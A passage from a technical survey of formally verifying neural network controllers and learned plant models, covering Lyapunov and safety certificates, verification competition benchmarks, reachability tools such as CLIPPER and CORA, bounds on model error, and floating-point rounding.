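| Vehicle following a path | 2 | 11.7 s | 13.3 s |
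| Cart-pole | 4 | 129 s | 448 s |
| Planar aircraft | 6 | 217 s | 1,935 s |

Most of the 11.3 seconds for the pendulum was start-up time. On larger systems, α,β-CROWN's advantage grows to a factor of nine, but the last row compares the two verifiers on a smaller region than intended. Wu and colleagues meant to exclude only states in which all six variables were within 0.1 of zero, but their code excluded every state in which at least one variable was that close to zero, which removed 47 per cent of the box. With the error corrected, DITL could not finish training a controller for the aircraft.

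Yang and colleagues then trained their own controllers together with V. They found counterexamples by fast gradient search and ran the verifier only after training, whereas earlier methods had called a solver repeatedly during training.

| System | Inputs to the graph | Form of V | Verification time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | Network | 33 s |
| Vehicle following a path | 2 | Network | 39 s |
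| Planar quadrotor | 6 | Quadratic | 1.1 h |
| Pendulum, angle only | 4 | Quadratic | 94 s |
| Planar quadrotor with lidar | 8 | Quadratic | 8.9 h |

Yang and colleagues needed the level-set condition for the quadrotors. When they instead required V to decrease over the whole box, gradient search kept finding counterexamples during training, so they had no controller to verify.

In the last two systems, the controller does not receive the full state. The pendulum's controller gets only the angle, and the quadrotor's gets six distance measurements from a laser sensor. Another network, the observer, uses these measurements to update an estimate of the state. The verifier must cover every combination of state and estimation error, which doubles the number of inputs. It also needs two copies of the plant equations, one for the true state and one for the estimate. The next estimation error contains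 the difference between the two copies, which nearly cancel when the estimate is good. Bounding the copies separately would lose this cancellation, as happens with the two copies of V.

These were the first verified stability proofs for neural controllers that work from measurements instead of the full state, but the networks were small. Each controller had two to four hidden layers of 8 neurons. Yang and colleagues call the number of dimensions the main remaining obstacle.

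### Faster proofs and learned plants

Later work reduced the verification time in two ways. The first was to train with the verifier's bounds. Li and colleagues' procedure keeps a list of boxes covering the whole domain and penalizes every box whose lower bound is negative. If training cannot raise a box's bound above zero, it splits the box and continues with the parts. For the planar quadrotor, this gave a model that α,β-CROWN verified five times faster than one trained only on counterexamples.

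The second is a better verifier. Trimming boxes with Clip-and-Verify more than halved the total running time for neural Lyapunov functions, according to the α,β-CROWN team's entry in Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*.

The same team contributed a benchmark, LSNC-ReLU, to the competition. In it, a small ReLU network approximates the dynamics of the planar quadrotor, so the graph contains a learned controller, a learned plant and a certificate. The graph has six inputs and 275 parameters. Each problem is to prove stability on a randomly chosen ring of states, where V lies between two limits. The ring excludes the equilibrium, where the margin disappears. In 2026 the benchmark had 80 such problems, with an average time limit of about 27 seconds.

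The one-step condition can also include disturbances. In the version by Li and colleagues, V(next x) may exceed (1 − κ)·V(x) by an amount that depends on the disturbance. If this amount is at most ν, the loop stays inside the level set as long as ρ is at least ν/κ, because the guaranteed decrease in V is then at least ν when V(x) = ρ. With κ = 0.1 and ν = 0.02, ρ must be at least 0.2. Each component of the disturbance adds an input, as in the cart-pole test.

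### Cersyve: nine safety certificates

The benchmark Cersyve-9 tests safety certificates. It comes from Yang, Hu and colleagues (2024), *Scalable Synthesis of Formally Verified Neural Value Function for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*. Each of its nine tasks has a function h(x) that is at most 0 when the state x is safe. For example, h can be an obstacle's radius minus the distance to its centre. The ideal certificate is the value function, which gives the largest value h ever takes on the trajectory starting at x. If that value is at most 0, the loop stays safe forever.

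This function satisfies V(x) = max(h(x), V(next x)), and the researchers train a network to satisfy a slightly modified form of this equation. A trained network never satisfies it exactly, so the verifier checks two weaker properties that are enough for safety:

- Constraint satisfaction: if V(x) ≤ 0, then h(x) ≤ 0.
- Forward invariance: if V(x) ≤ 0, then V(next x) ≤ 0.

The first property makes every state in the set safe, and the second keeps the loop in the set.

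Standard verifiers check whether the output of one network can enter a forbidden region, but constraint satisfaction and forward invariance each involve two functions. Yang, Hu and colleagues therefore combine the two functions into one network with two outputs. The outputs are V(x) and h(x) for constraint satisfaction, and V(x) and V(f(x, π(x))) for forward invariance. A counterexample is a state where the first output is at most 0 and the second is positive. A stability proof uses the same either-or condition, but with the decrease condition in place of the condition on h(x) or V(f(x, π(x))).

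The difficult states here lie near the surface where V = 0, because a state just inside the surface may move to another state just inside it. A Lyapunov proof, by contrast, has its smallest margin at a single point, the equilibrium, which takes far fewer small boxes to cover than a surface.

To use a mixed-integer solver, Yang, Hu and colleagues had to make every part of the graph piecewise linear. They kept linear plant equations and replaced nonlinear ones with residual next-state models that have two hidden layers of 32 ReLUs. V has hidden layers of the same size. They replaced nonlinear safety constraints with networks that have two layers of 16 units. Except in the robot-dog task, the controller is a linear function with limits on its output, which a few ReLUs can represent.

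| Task | State variables | Plant | Time for the final proof | Safe states covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Double integrator | 2 | Linear equations | 0.5 s | 94% |
| Pendulum | 2 | Network | 3.9 s | 96% |
| Unicycle | 3 | Network | 11.6 s | 91% |
| Lane keeping | 4 | Linear equations | 1.4 s | 75% |
| Quadrotor | 4 | Network | 2.9 s | 91% |
| Cart-pole | 4 | Network | 171.5 s | 40% |
| Point mass | 4 | Network | 48.2 s | 59% |
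| Robot dog | 5 | Network for the whole loop | 311.9 s | 87% |
| Robot arm | 6 | Linear equations | 5.5 s | 40% |

The last column gives the share of safe states that the certificate covers, estimated from 100-step simulations. The times are for the researchers' own verifier, which solves a mixed-integer program on an eight-core desktop processor and uses CROWN only to compute the input ranges of the ReLUs. The times depend more on the plant than on the number of state variables. The robot arm has the most variables but a linear plant, and its proof took 5.5 seconds. The solver splits on neurons, so a learned plant adds cases to check.

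Training matters at least as much. Yang, Hu and colleagues add a training penalty when two nearby states activate different neurons, which reduces the number of linear pieces in the network. For the unicycle, this cut the time for the final proof from 2,598 seconds to 11.6. For the quadrotor, training and verification together did not finish within two hours with neither this penalty nor weight decay. The final proof took 141 seconds with ordinary weight decay and 2.9 seconds with the new penalty.

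### The robot dog

In the robot-dog task, a four-legged robot runs to a goal while avoiding an obstacle. Its state consists of its speed and the positions of the goal and the obstacle. Its controller is a neural network trained by reinforcement learning. Yang, Hu and colleagues recorded the robot running under this controller and fitted one network to the closed loop, instead of modelling the robot separately and connecting the controller to that model.

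The graph then has no control input, no separate controller and no skip connection around a controller. The state still reaches the output by several paths: through the first copy of V, through the fitted network and, if that network predicts a change of state, along the identity path. The forward-invariance graph has 192 ReLUs, 64 in each of the two copies of V and 64 in the fitted network. Fitting one network is simpler than joining two, but a new controller requires new data and a new fit.

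The task also shows why a trained certificate needs a proof. He and colleagues, who designed the robot's controller, had trained a value network to decide when a backup controller should take over, but had not verified the network. Yang, Hu and colleagues found a starting state that this network classed as safe because its value there was negative. Along the simulated trajectory, the value rose above zero and the robot violated the constraint. The verified certificate had a positive value on the whole trajectory, including at the starting state.

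### Cersyve in the verification competitions

Yang, Hu and colleagues chose a mixed-integer solver because they expected α,β-CROWN and similar verifiers to do worse on such small networks. VNN-COMP, the annual neural network verifier competition, has since used Cersyve as a benchmark open to all tools, with networks of 1,000 to 4,000 parameters. Five of the seven ranked tools entered this benchmark in 2025 and 11 of 13 did in 2026, including α,β-CROWN both times.

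According to Ladner and colleagues, the 2026 edition had 12 Cersyve problems with a combined time limit of 0.3 hours, or about 90 seconds each. That is less time than the mixed-integer program needed for the cart-pole or the robot dog, although the competition used different hardware. A proof or a valid counterexample earns 10 points, and a wrong answer loses 150, which is more than a tool can earn on all 12 problems. Each tool's points are then divided by those of the best tool on the benchmark, so Cersyve counts as much in the final score as a text-classification benchmark with 1,080 problems.

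α,β-CROWN finished first overall in both years. In 2025, NeuralSAT came second and PyRAT third. In 2026, second place went to vibecheck, which a team at Stony Brook University built in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, followed by PyRAT and NeuralSAT. These places rank the tools across all benchmarks, most of which have nothing to do with control. They show that α,β-CROWN is the strongest general verifier, but not how many Cersyve problems it solved.

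SuperSimple's result gives a rough idea of how much splitting contributes. The tool searches for counterexamples, then runs CROWN and α-CROWN from auto_LiRPA once, without branch and bound. It entered every benchmark in 2026 and finished ninth.

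## Control benchmarks: one joint graph against other methods

A safety certificate can show that a control loop never becomes unsafe, but not that it reaches a goal by a deadline. Showing that requires reachable sets over many steps, which several families of tools compute. The broadest comparison between these tools and a joint graph uses plants given by equations. Its benchmarks come from ARCH-COMP, an annual friendly competition for tools that verify control systems. They include cars, pendulums, aircraft and a spacecraft, each with a neural network controller.

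The original plants are differential equations, which give the rate of change F(x, u) of the state. A forward Euler step turns them into discrete time:

next x = x + δ·F(x, π(x)),

where δ is the length of the step. This is the form of a residual next-state model, with equations in place of the network N. The graph has the same identity path, skip connection and path through the controller, and only the nodes inside F are different.

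### The rival tools

CORA, a MATLAB tool from the Technical University of Munich, encloses states in polynomial zonotopes. A zonotope is the set of points reached by starting at a centre and adding several vectors, each scaled by its own factor between −1 and 1. A polynomial zonotope also allows products of these factors, so it can be curved. *Open- and Closed-Loop Neural Network Verification using Polynomial Zonotopes* (2022) argues that convex enclosures are often too loose for verification because the output sets of networks have such complex shapes.

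CROWN-Reach and immrax analyse the network and the plant separately. CROWN-Reach, by members of the α,β-CROWN team, bounds the controller with auto_LiRPA and the plant with Taylor models. It inserts the controller's linear bounds into the Taylor model, which preserves the dependence of the control input on the state. immrax combines CROWN bounds on the controller with interval analysis of the plant. Jafarpour, Harapanahalli and Coogan (2023) describe the idea behind immrax in *Interval reachability of nonlinear dynamical systems with neural network controllers*. They embed the closed loop in a larger system that tracks lower and upper bounds on the state, so simulating one trajectory of that system gives a box containing the state at each time.

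Mixed-integer tools write the plant and the controller as constraints of one optimization problem. For a ReLU with output y and an input x between l < 0 and u > 0, Akinwande, Sidrane and colleagues (2025), in *Polyhedral Enclosures*, use a variable z that must be 0 or 1 and require

y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, y ≤ uz and y ≤ x − l(1 − z).

Each ReLU, y = max(0, x), is encoded with a 0–1 variable z. The encoding is exact because z = 1 forces y = x and z = 0 forces y = 0. OvertPoly and the older OVERTVerify replace the plant's curves with piecewise linear bounds. The solver may have to try many combinations of the 0–1 variables, and every unrolled step adds more variables. On an attitude control task, OVERTVerify took more than three hours at three unrolled steps. OvertPoly took less than three hours at 20 steps, but its sets were several orders of magnitude larger in volume.

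### Turning plant equations into nodes with free slopes

CLIPPER, which Akinwande and colleagues published in September 2026, encloses the plant the same way OvertPoly does but replaces the integer solver with linear bound propagation. Both methods lay a grid over the variables that a plant function depends on and assign a lower and an upper value to each grid point. They choose these values so that linear interpolation between the points gives lower and upper bounds on the function everywhere.

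To use the enclosure as a node in a graph for auto_LiRPA, CLIPPER needs one linear lower bound and one linear upper bound. It can choose any slope for each, then shift the lower line up until it touches one of the lower values and the upper line down until it touches one of the upper values. A line that is below the lower values at all grid points is also below everything interpolated between them, and the same argument applies to the upper line, so the bounds are sound for every slope. CLIPPER tunes the slopes by gradient steps, much as α-CROWN does for ReLUs.

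One example is x² for x between 0 and 2, with grid points at 0, 1 and 2. The true values 0, 1 and 4 work as upper values because the curve runs below the straight lines between them. It is never more than 0.25 below, so −0.25, 0.75 and 3.75 work as lower values. The linear bounds with a slope of 2 are 2x − 1.25 and 2x, which are 1.25 apart. If CLIPPER splits the range at 1, it can use a slope of 1 on the left and 3 on the right, which shrinks the gap to 0.25 on both sides.

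A function of several variables, such as speed times the cosine of the heading, becomes one node with a slope for each variable. Otherwise, auto_LiRPA would relax the cosine and then the product.

### Splitting a state in the middle of the run

CLIPPER's branch and bound can split a controller neuron, the initial set, or the state at any later step. Ordinary network verification has no equivalent to splitting a later state. In an image classifier, a hidden layer may have hundreds of neurons, and splitting one doesn't change the ranges of the others. In an unrolled loop, everything after step t depends on the past only through the state at step t. That state has as few variables as the initial one, so splitting one of them works like splitting an input of the remaining loop, and narrows the range of every later node that depends on that variable.

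A later cut can also replace several early ones. A unicycle's next position depends on its current position, speed and heading. To halve the range of the next position by cutting the initial set, we may have to halve the ranges of all three, which gives eight boxes instead of the two we get by cutting the next position directly.

In the hand-worked loop, step-by-step CROWN with its usual slopes gives [−1, 0.5] after one step and [−1, 0.75] after two. The verifier can tighten the second range by splitting the first at zero. On [−1, 0], the controller's neuron is always off and the second step leaves the state unchanged. On [0, 0.5], the neuron is always on and the second step maps the interval to [−0.25, 0]. The union of the two results is the exact range after two steps, [−1, 0].

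The relaxations for one part are valid only for trajectories that go through that part. On the part [−1, 0], for example, the verifier may treat the controller as switched off, which would be wrong for a trajectory at 0.4 after step 1. CLIPPER therefore restarts the one-step boxes from each part, relaxes the later nodes over the resulting ranges, and runs the backward pass over the remaining steps only. Every trajectory goes through at least one part, so the property holds if it is verified for every part.

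If a cut falls between two grid lines, CLIPPER extends each part's enclosures outwards to the next line. With grid lines at 0.25 and 0.5 and a cut at 0.3, the enclosures for the lower part extend up to 0.5 and those for the upper part start at 0.25. The overlap makes the bounds somewhat looser but ensures that every state is covered.

To choose a cut, CLIPPER computes the gradient of the bound with respect to each node and picks the node with the largest gradient. On the ARCH-COMP benchmarks, it never picked a neuron. The unicycle's controller has 500 neurons, but only seven were unstable in the first pass, and most of the error came from the plant equations.

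### Results in discrete time

Akinwande and colleagues tested the tools on 12 instances. By their count, eight specifications are true and four are false. Where the specification is false, there is nothing to prove, so the test was only whether a tool could compute the reachable sets. The table gives times in seconds, with a dash where a tool failed or did not support the instance:

| Instance (state variables) | True? | CLIPPER | CORA | immrax | CROWN-Reach | OvertPoly |
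|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control (6) | Yes | 0.5 | 60.4 | 10.0 | – | 12.0 |
| TORA 1 (4) | Yes | 0.7 | 2.0 | 6.1 | – | 562 |
| TORA 2 (4) | No | 0.3 | 17.3 | 12.7 | 0.8 | – |
| TORA 3 (4) | No | 0.1 | 1.4 | 8.1 | 0.7 | – |
| Unicycle (4) | Yes | 79.1 | 13.3 | – | – | 3,941 |
| Pendulum (2) | No | 0.2 | 0.7 | 3.8 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Airplane (12) | No | 14.6 | – | 61.1 | – | – |
| Attitude control (6) | Yes | 3.5 | – | 20.0 | 2.4 | – |
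| Quadrotor (12) | Yes | – | – | – | – | – |
| Spacecraft docking (4) | Yes | – | – | – | – | – |
| Navigation 1 (4) | Yes | 865 | 265 | – | – | – |
| Navigation 2 (4) | Yes | 106 | 7.4 | – | – | – |

TORA is a cart on a spring, stabilized by a rotating weight. CLIPPER handled 10 instances, CORA eight, immrax seven, and CROWN-Reach and OvertPoly four each. OVERTVerify handled the same four as OvertPoly and took up to 16,348 seconds. Six of CLIPPER's results are proofs of true specifications, compared with five for CORA, three each for immrax and OvertPoly, and one for CROWN-Reach. CLIPPER's one extra proof over CORA is for attitude control.

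The mixed-integer tools failed mainly because they accept only ReLU controllers. Seven of the eight instances they could not attempt use sigmoid or tanh, which CLIPPER relaxes like any other node.

CLIPPER was the fastest tool on six instances, although it ran partly on a graphics card. CORA was faster on the unicycle and both navigation tasks.

Some of the differences come from how the researchers ran the rival tools. In the OvertPoly paper, CORA failed on TORA 1 and the unicycle. In the CLIPPER paper, a 2026 version of CORA, using its own recursive splitting, proved both within 14 seconds. CROWN-Reach has no discrete-time mode, so Akinwande and colleagues replaced its continuous integration with the Euler step. With its other settings unchanged, it failed on cruise control, which it proves in 2.9 seconds in continuous time. CROWN-Reach's low score is therefore weak evidence against analysing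 plant and network separately. The benchmarks chosen also favour CLIPPER, because they include only instances that it supports.

The choice of controller can affect running time more than the choice of tool. When the OvertPoly team trained a new controller for TORA 1 with the same number and size of layers as the original, OvertPoly's time fell from 562 seconds to 2.

### Boxes and turning sets

CORA computed the smallest final set on six instances, CLIPPER on two, and immrax and CROWN-Reach on one each. CLIPPER converts its bounds to a box at every step it reports, and by default it starts the next step from that box. A box fits a rotated set badly, as the square rotated by 45 degrees showed. Rotating a zonotope's centre and line segments gives exactly the rotated set.

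Boxes also fit curved sets poorly. Suppose a vehicle starts at the origin with a heading between −0.5 and 0.5 radians and drives one metre. Its possible positions form an arc from (0.88, −0.48) through (1, 0) to (0.88, 0.48). The smallest box around the arc includes the corners (1, ±0.48), which the vehicle cannot reach. A polynomial zonotope can follow the arc closely with the points (1 − s²/8, s/2), where the single factor s ranges from −1 to 1, plus a small allowance for the approximation error.

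Akinwande and colleagues consider this the likely reason for CORA's advantage on the unicycle and the navigation tasks, where the vehicles turn. CLIPPER compensates by splitting more, which takes time. On the first navigation task, CLIPPER ended with a smaller set than CORA but took three times as long.

The computation CORA's shapes require grows with the number of state variables and the size of the network. CLIPPER handled two instances that CORA did not, one with 12 state variables and one with six.

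### What the enclosures and later cuts contribute

CLIPPER's enclosures save time but lose precision. In one test, Akinwande and colleagues bounded the unicycle's state at step 15 with three kinds of relaxation, using 50 gradient steps for each and no splitting:

| Relaxation of the plant | Volume at step 15 | Time |
|---|---|---|
| One enclosure per plant function | 4.07 × 10⁻⁶ | 12.4 s |
| Separate OVERT bounds for each operation | 1.23 × 10⁻⁶ | 88.3 s |
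| CROWN's own relaxations for each operation | 1.21 × 10⁻⁶ | 88.0 s |

CROWN's native relaxations gave a set about 3.3 times smaller in volume but took seven times as long. With four state variables, this means the ranges are about 26 per cent narrower on average. A user who can accept the extra time can therefore write the unicycle equations as ordinary PyTorch code for auto_LiRPA and get the tighter relaxations without CLIPPER's additions.

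Cuts at later steps bring a smaller gain. Adding them made the final sets 1.4 and 1.7 times smaller than cutting the initial set alone, but narrowed their ranges by only about 8 per cent on average. For attitude control, the run with later cuts took 2,619 seconds, while the ordinary proof took 3.5 seconds, so later cuts are worth the time mainly when a proof narrowly fails.

### The same plants in continuous time

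In the competition itself, the plants evolve continuously, while the controller reads the state at fixed intervals and holds its output in between. In *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (2026), Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues compared CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach on the same server. CLIPPER did not take part. JuliaReach uses Taylor models for the plant and zonotopes for the controller.

The 12 benchmarks have 23 instances. CROWN-Reach settled 21 of them with a proof or a counterexample, CORA 20 and JuliaReach 15. CORA also proved the cart-pole benchmark, but only from an initial set 40 per cent as wide in each variable. The times in seconds for some of the harder proofs were:

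| Instance | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|
| TORA with ReLU controller | 9.0 | 2.9 | 65.6 |
| Unicycle | 8.0 | 10.5 | 7.1 |
| Attitude control | 5.2 | 3.2 | 7.2 |
| Double pendulum, less robust controller | Not proved | 67.3 | 824.7 |
| Navigation, standard controller | 411.6 | 134.9 | Not proved |
| Navigation, robust controller | 2.3 | 22.5 | 7.6 |
| Quadrotor | 33.4 | 3,465.8 | Not proved |

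CROWN-Reach relied on splitting the initial set for several of these proofs. It used 225 boxes for the double pendulum, 1,024 for the quadrotor and 640 for the standard navigation controller. The robust navigation controller, which was trained on sets of states instead of single points, needed only 25. CORA proved the quadrotor safe about 100 times faster than CROWN-Reach did.

immrax assumes that the controller reacts continuously instead of holding its output, so it analyses a different loop. It reported results for six instances. On the single pendulum, it found a violation, while the other three tools proved the specification for the original loop.

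None of the tools settled the docking benchmark. Sasaki and colleagues attribute this to its nonlinear safety condition, which lets the spacecraft move faster when it is further away. A box bounds speed and distance separately, so it loses the connection between them.

Euler steps can also change whether a system meets its specification. The single pendulum and TORA with the sigmoid and tanh controllers meet their specifications in continuous time, but Akinwande and colleagues found that the discrete versions do not. For a cart on a spring with unit frequency, like TORA's, each Euler step of length δ multiplies the amplitude by √(1 + δ²), although the real amplitude would stay constant without forcing. With δ = 0.5, the amplitude triples in ten steps.

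This also casts doubt on one entry in the discrete comparison. Akinwande and colleagues list a step of 1 second for TORA 1. The cart starts near 0.65 with a velocity near −0.65, so three Euler steps of that length take it to about 0, −1.3 and then −2.6. The third step puts it outside the safe range, which ends at −2, and the control input cannot affect the cart's position before the fourth step. The proof must therefore use a shorter step. The OvertPoly paper used 0.1 seconds, and the later comparison repeats its solving times. If CLIPPER used the same step, its 20 steps cover 2 seconds, not the 20 seconds in the competition.

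### What carries over to plants that are networks

The whole graph structure carries over to a learned plant model, because an Euler step has the same form as a residual next-state model. Splitting a later state should also work, because it requires only that the state at that step determines the rest of the run, apart from disturbances. A learned discrete-time model needs no Euler conversion.

CLIPPER's enclosures are less useful for learned plants. auto_LiRPA can already relax the operations in a network, and a grid over all the inputs of a dynamics network grows exponentially with the number of inputs. The learned cart-pole model has five inputs, so ten grid points per input would make 100,000 points. The seven-fold saving in time on the unicycle is therefore weak evidence about learned plants.

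The other tools would also face a different problem if the plant were a neural network. Taylor models suit smooth equations, but Shen and Chou note that linear Taylor models become loose when they pass through a network, and higher-order ones take too much computation. DiffReach therefore uses CROWN for networks and then returns to linear forms. Mixed-integer tools can encode a ReLU plant exactly, as in the Cersyve benchmark, but each time step then adds the plant's unstable neurons to the controller's. CORA can enclose networks as well as equations, but the only networks it encloses in these benchmarks are controllers.

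The preference for splitting states over neurons may not carry over to learned plants. It arose with small controllers and plants whose equations contain many products and sines. In a learned plant, the error comes from the neurons instead, so splitting them could help more.

CLIPPER was tested on large networks only once, with modest results. Akinwande and colleagues applied it to the image-based braking system of Cai and colleagues, where 3,868 of the 10,000 cells had remained undecided at 20 control periods per second. CLIPPER proved 1,116 of them safe. For 1,105 of these, the proof needed only the facts that the controller cannot accelerate the car and that drag slows it down, so the car would stop in time even without braking. Only the other 11 proofs depended on bounding the networks. Akinwande and colleagues expect the remaining 2,752 cells to need neuron splits, which CLIPPER supports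 but did not select in any of their tests.

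## From the learned model to the real plant: model error and rounding

A bound on the joined graph applies to the dynamics network and may not hold for the real plant. If CROWN proves that the next state lies in [−1, 0.5], every next state the network predicts lies in that range, but the plant may still move to 0.6.

Published proofs often don't account for the difference between the learned plant and the original equations. In the stability benchmark LSNC-ReLU, the six inputs are the six state variables of the planar quadrotor, so no input represents this difference. A proof on this benchmark therefore shows only that the approximating network is stable under its controller.

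### Model error as an extra input

To extend a proof to the plant, we need a limit on the network's error. Suppose that for every state x and control input u in a known region, each coordinate of the true next state differs from the prediction f(x, u) by at most ε. The plant then follows

next x = f(x, π(x)) + d,

where each coordinate of d lies between −ε and ε and may change at every step. As Mathiesen and colleagues point out, every trajectory of the original system is also a trajectory of this disturbed network. A bound that holds for all permitted values of d therefore covers the plant.

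In step-by-step analysis, the verifier only has to widen each box by ε on every side. In unrolled analysis, d becomes an input of the graph, as the disturbance did in the cart-pole test. For one step of a residual model with n state variables, the code is:

```python
def forward(self, z):
    x, d = z[:, :self.n], z[:, self.n:]
    u = self.controller(x)
    return x + self.dt * self.net(torch.cat((x, u), dim=1)) + d
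```

Adding d causes no looseness in this step, but each unrolled step adds n inputs.

### How the error accumulates

Consider a loop with one state variable that multiplies any deviation by at most L in each step. Let e be the largest possible distance between the real state and the model's prediction after some number of steps. One step later, the loop has multiplied this distance by at most L, and the model has added a new error of at most ε, so the distance is at most Le + ε. Starting from zero, the limits are ε, then ε(1 + L), and after T steps

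ε(1 + L + … + L^(T−1)).

For ε = 0.01, this gives:

| Steps | L = 0.9 | L = 1 | L = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.065 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| 50 | 0.099 | 0.50 | 11.6 |
| 100 | 0.100 | 1.00 | 1,378 |

If L is below 1, the total never exceeds ε/(1 − L), which is 0.1 for L = 0.9 and ε = 0.01. If L is above 1, the total grows exponentially, and a more accurate model extends the usable horizon only slightly. With L = 1.1, halving ε adds about seven steps to a horizon that is already long.

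The proof has to use the factor that the verifier can establish. Take the loop next x = x + 0.1u with u = −x, which multiplies deviations by 0.9. On the joined graph, the two paths from x partly cancel and the verifier gets 0.9. If it bounds the controller separately, a state between −r and r gives a control input between −r and r, so the verifier can only bound the next state between −1.1r and 1.1r. A model error of 0.01 at each step then adds 11.6 to the bound after 50 steps, instead of 0.1.

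Shen and Chou's DiffReach instead uses the radius of the initial set to represent sensing errors, modelling errors and external disturbances together. This is a weak substitute for adding an error at every step, because a stable loop shrinks the initial deviation while new errors keep entering. With L = 0.9, an initial radius of 0.01 contributes only 0.00005 after 50 steps. The initial radius would have to be about 19 to cover a per-step error of 0.01 after the same 50 steps. The difference is small over the few actions that DiffReach's planner executes before it measures the state again.

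### Proving an error limit from equations

Mathiesen and colleagues prove such a limit for networks that approximate known equations. They cut the region into boxes and treat each box as follows:

1. Replace the equations by their first-order Taylor expansion at the centre of the box, which is a linear function, plus an interval that covers everything the expansion leaves out.
2. If this interval is wider than ε, split the box.
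3. Otherwise, ask the solver Marabou whether the network can differ from any value in this linear band by ε or more.
4. If it cannot, the error limit holds throughout the box.
5. If Marabou finds a candidate, evaluate the original equations there. An error above ε is a real counterexample. A smaller error means that the band was too wide, so split the box and try again.

For example, the tangent to x² at the centre of a box with half-width r is at most r² too low. With ε = 0.01, r can be at most 0.1, so repeated halving cuts the range from −1 to 1 into 16 boxes before Marabou runs. The method handles each output separately, and an output whose equation is linear needs no cuts to reduce this error.

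Most of the test systems are differential equations, so ε limits the error in the rate of change. The networks below have three hidden layers of 64 neurons. The last column gives the time for an earlier method based on dReal, a solver that reasons about the nonlinear equations directly:

| System | State variables | ε | Time | Time with dReal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water tank | 1 | 0.007 | 0.56 s | 459 s |
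| Jet engine | 2 | 0.012 | 19.3 s | Over 1 h |
| Van der Pol oscillator | 2 | 0.25 | 48.8 s | Over 1 h |
| Steam governor | 3 | 0.06 | 69.5 s | Over 1 h |

The largest system, a spacecraft with five state variables and two control inputs, took 94.5 seconds. In a discrete-time graph with Euler steps of length h, a verifier using one of these limits would set the error to hε plus a limit on the error of the Euler step itself.

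Mathiesen and colleagues use CROWN only when the reference is itself a network. They trained a network with five layers of 1,024 neurons on the Lorenz system, a chaotic system with three state variables, and then trained a second network with 128 neurons per layer to imitate the first. The usual formula for the Taylor error does not apply to a ReLU network, because it has kinks, so they replaced the Taylor band with CROWN's linear bounds on the large network. They proved ε = 0.6 in 89 hours, processing 3.5 million boxes.

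The compressed network would make a joined graph much smaller, but its error limit is probably too large for long runs. The training data use steps of 0.02 time units, so 50 steps cover one time unit. If 0.6 is the error per step, the error over those 50 steps can reach 30 even without amplification, and 30 is half the width of the region in each variable. The proof compares the small network only with the large one. Connecting the small network to the Lorenz equations would also require an error limit for the large network, which would be added to the first.

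### When only measurements exist

The method needs a linear band that contains the plant's true behaviour at every point of a box. The plant's equations provide such a band, but measurements give the behaviour only at the points measured.

A low average test error does not guarantee that the error is small everywhere in the region. In another experiment, Mathiesen and colleagues checked a network that predicts the next 50 states of a system with two variables. Its mean squared error on validation data was 0.002, or a typical error of about 0.045. They still found two initial states, near a corner of the region, with errors above 0.1 across 29 outputs in total. They certified the limit of 0.1 on 99.03 per cent of the region.

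Measurements can support a proof if the engineer also knows a Lipschitz constant K, meaning that the plant's next state never changes by more than K times the largest change in any input. Each measurement then bounds the next state throughout a box around it. But with K = 1 and inputs between −1 and 1, keeping the next state within 0.01 of a measured one takes a grid with 100 values per input. For a cart-pole with four state variables and one control input, that is ten billion measurements. K also has to come from knowledge of the plant, because the steepest change in the data gives only a lower bound on K.

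The remaining option is a statistical limit on the error, which conformal prediction gives without assuming a particular distribution of errors. Suppose an engineer records 999 new runs of the real loop and notes the largest one-step prediction error in each. If the next run comes from the same conditions, there is at least a 99 per cent probability that its largest error is no greater than the 990th smallest of these numbers. Using that number as ε gives reachable sets that contain the next run with at least that probability, as long as the verifier's bounds are sound.

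Scoring whole runs is important because a limit that holds for 99 per cent of individual steps could fail somewhere in half of all 50-step runs. The guarantee is also weaker than a proof over every initial state, because the failures may all come from one small group of initial states. It lapses if conditions change. A new controller takes the plant to different states, so it needs new runs. The verifier NNV uses conformal prediction on large networks for similar reasons of scale, and its developers, quoted by Ladner and colleagues, also note that the guarantees are only probabilistic.

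### Staying where the error limit holds

An error limit proved for states between −1 and 1 does not apply to a state at 1.1, so the safety proof must show that the loop stays in the region where the limit holds. If the dynamics network also takes the control input, that region consists of pairs of states and control inputs, and the verifier must check both.

The same analysis can do this one step at a time. The initial set lies in the region, so the error limit applies to the first step, and the computed set after that step contains every real state. If this set and its control inputs also lie in the region, the limit applies to the second step, and so on. Checking only the final set is not enough, because the plant could leave the region at an earlier step without the computed sets containing its state. In unrolled analysis, the module must return the intermediate states and control inputs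 as additional outputs.

Loose bounds can now invalidate a proof as well as weaken it. In the loop that multiplies x by 0.9, suppose the error limit is 0.01 on the region [−1, 1] and the initial set fills that region. The joined graph gives [−0.91, 0.91] for the next state, which lies inside the region, so the real plant never leaves it. Bounding the controller separately gives [−1.11, 1.11]. Because this interval extends outside the region, the proof has no valid error limit from the second step on.

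If the error proof succeeds on only part of the region, Mathiesen and colleagues suggest excluding the rest, which a verifier can do by treating the uncertified boxes as unsafe states. They also allow a different ε in each box, which helps if the model is accurate near the target state and poor elsewhere. A computed set that touches several boxes then has to use the largest ε among them.

### Rounding in the controller and in the verifier

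The derivations of all these bounds use real numbers, but computers round. In single precision, one operation can change a result by about six parts in 100 million. The order of operations also matters. For example, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1.

*No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) argues that verifiers described as sound target the wrong network, because they bound the full-precision network rather than the deployed one. In a closed loop, this objection applies to the controller but not to the dynamics network, which never runs on the plant and only has to be the same mathematical function in the error proof and the safety proof. An engineer who can bound the controller's rounding error can add it to u as another input, just as d represents the model error. Tools that verify the controller's actual code could account for rounding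 directly, but *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) notes that they do not scale well to large networks.

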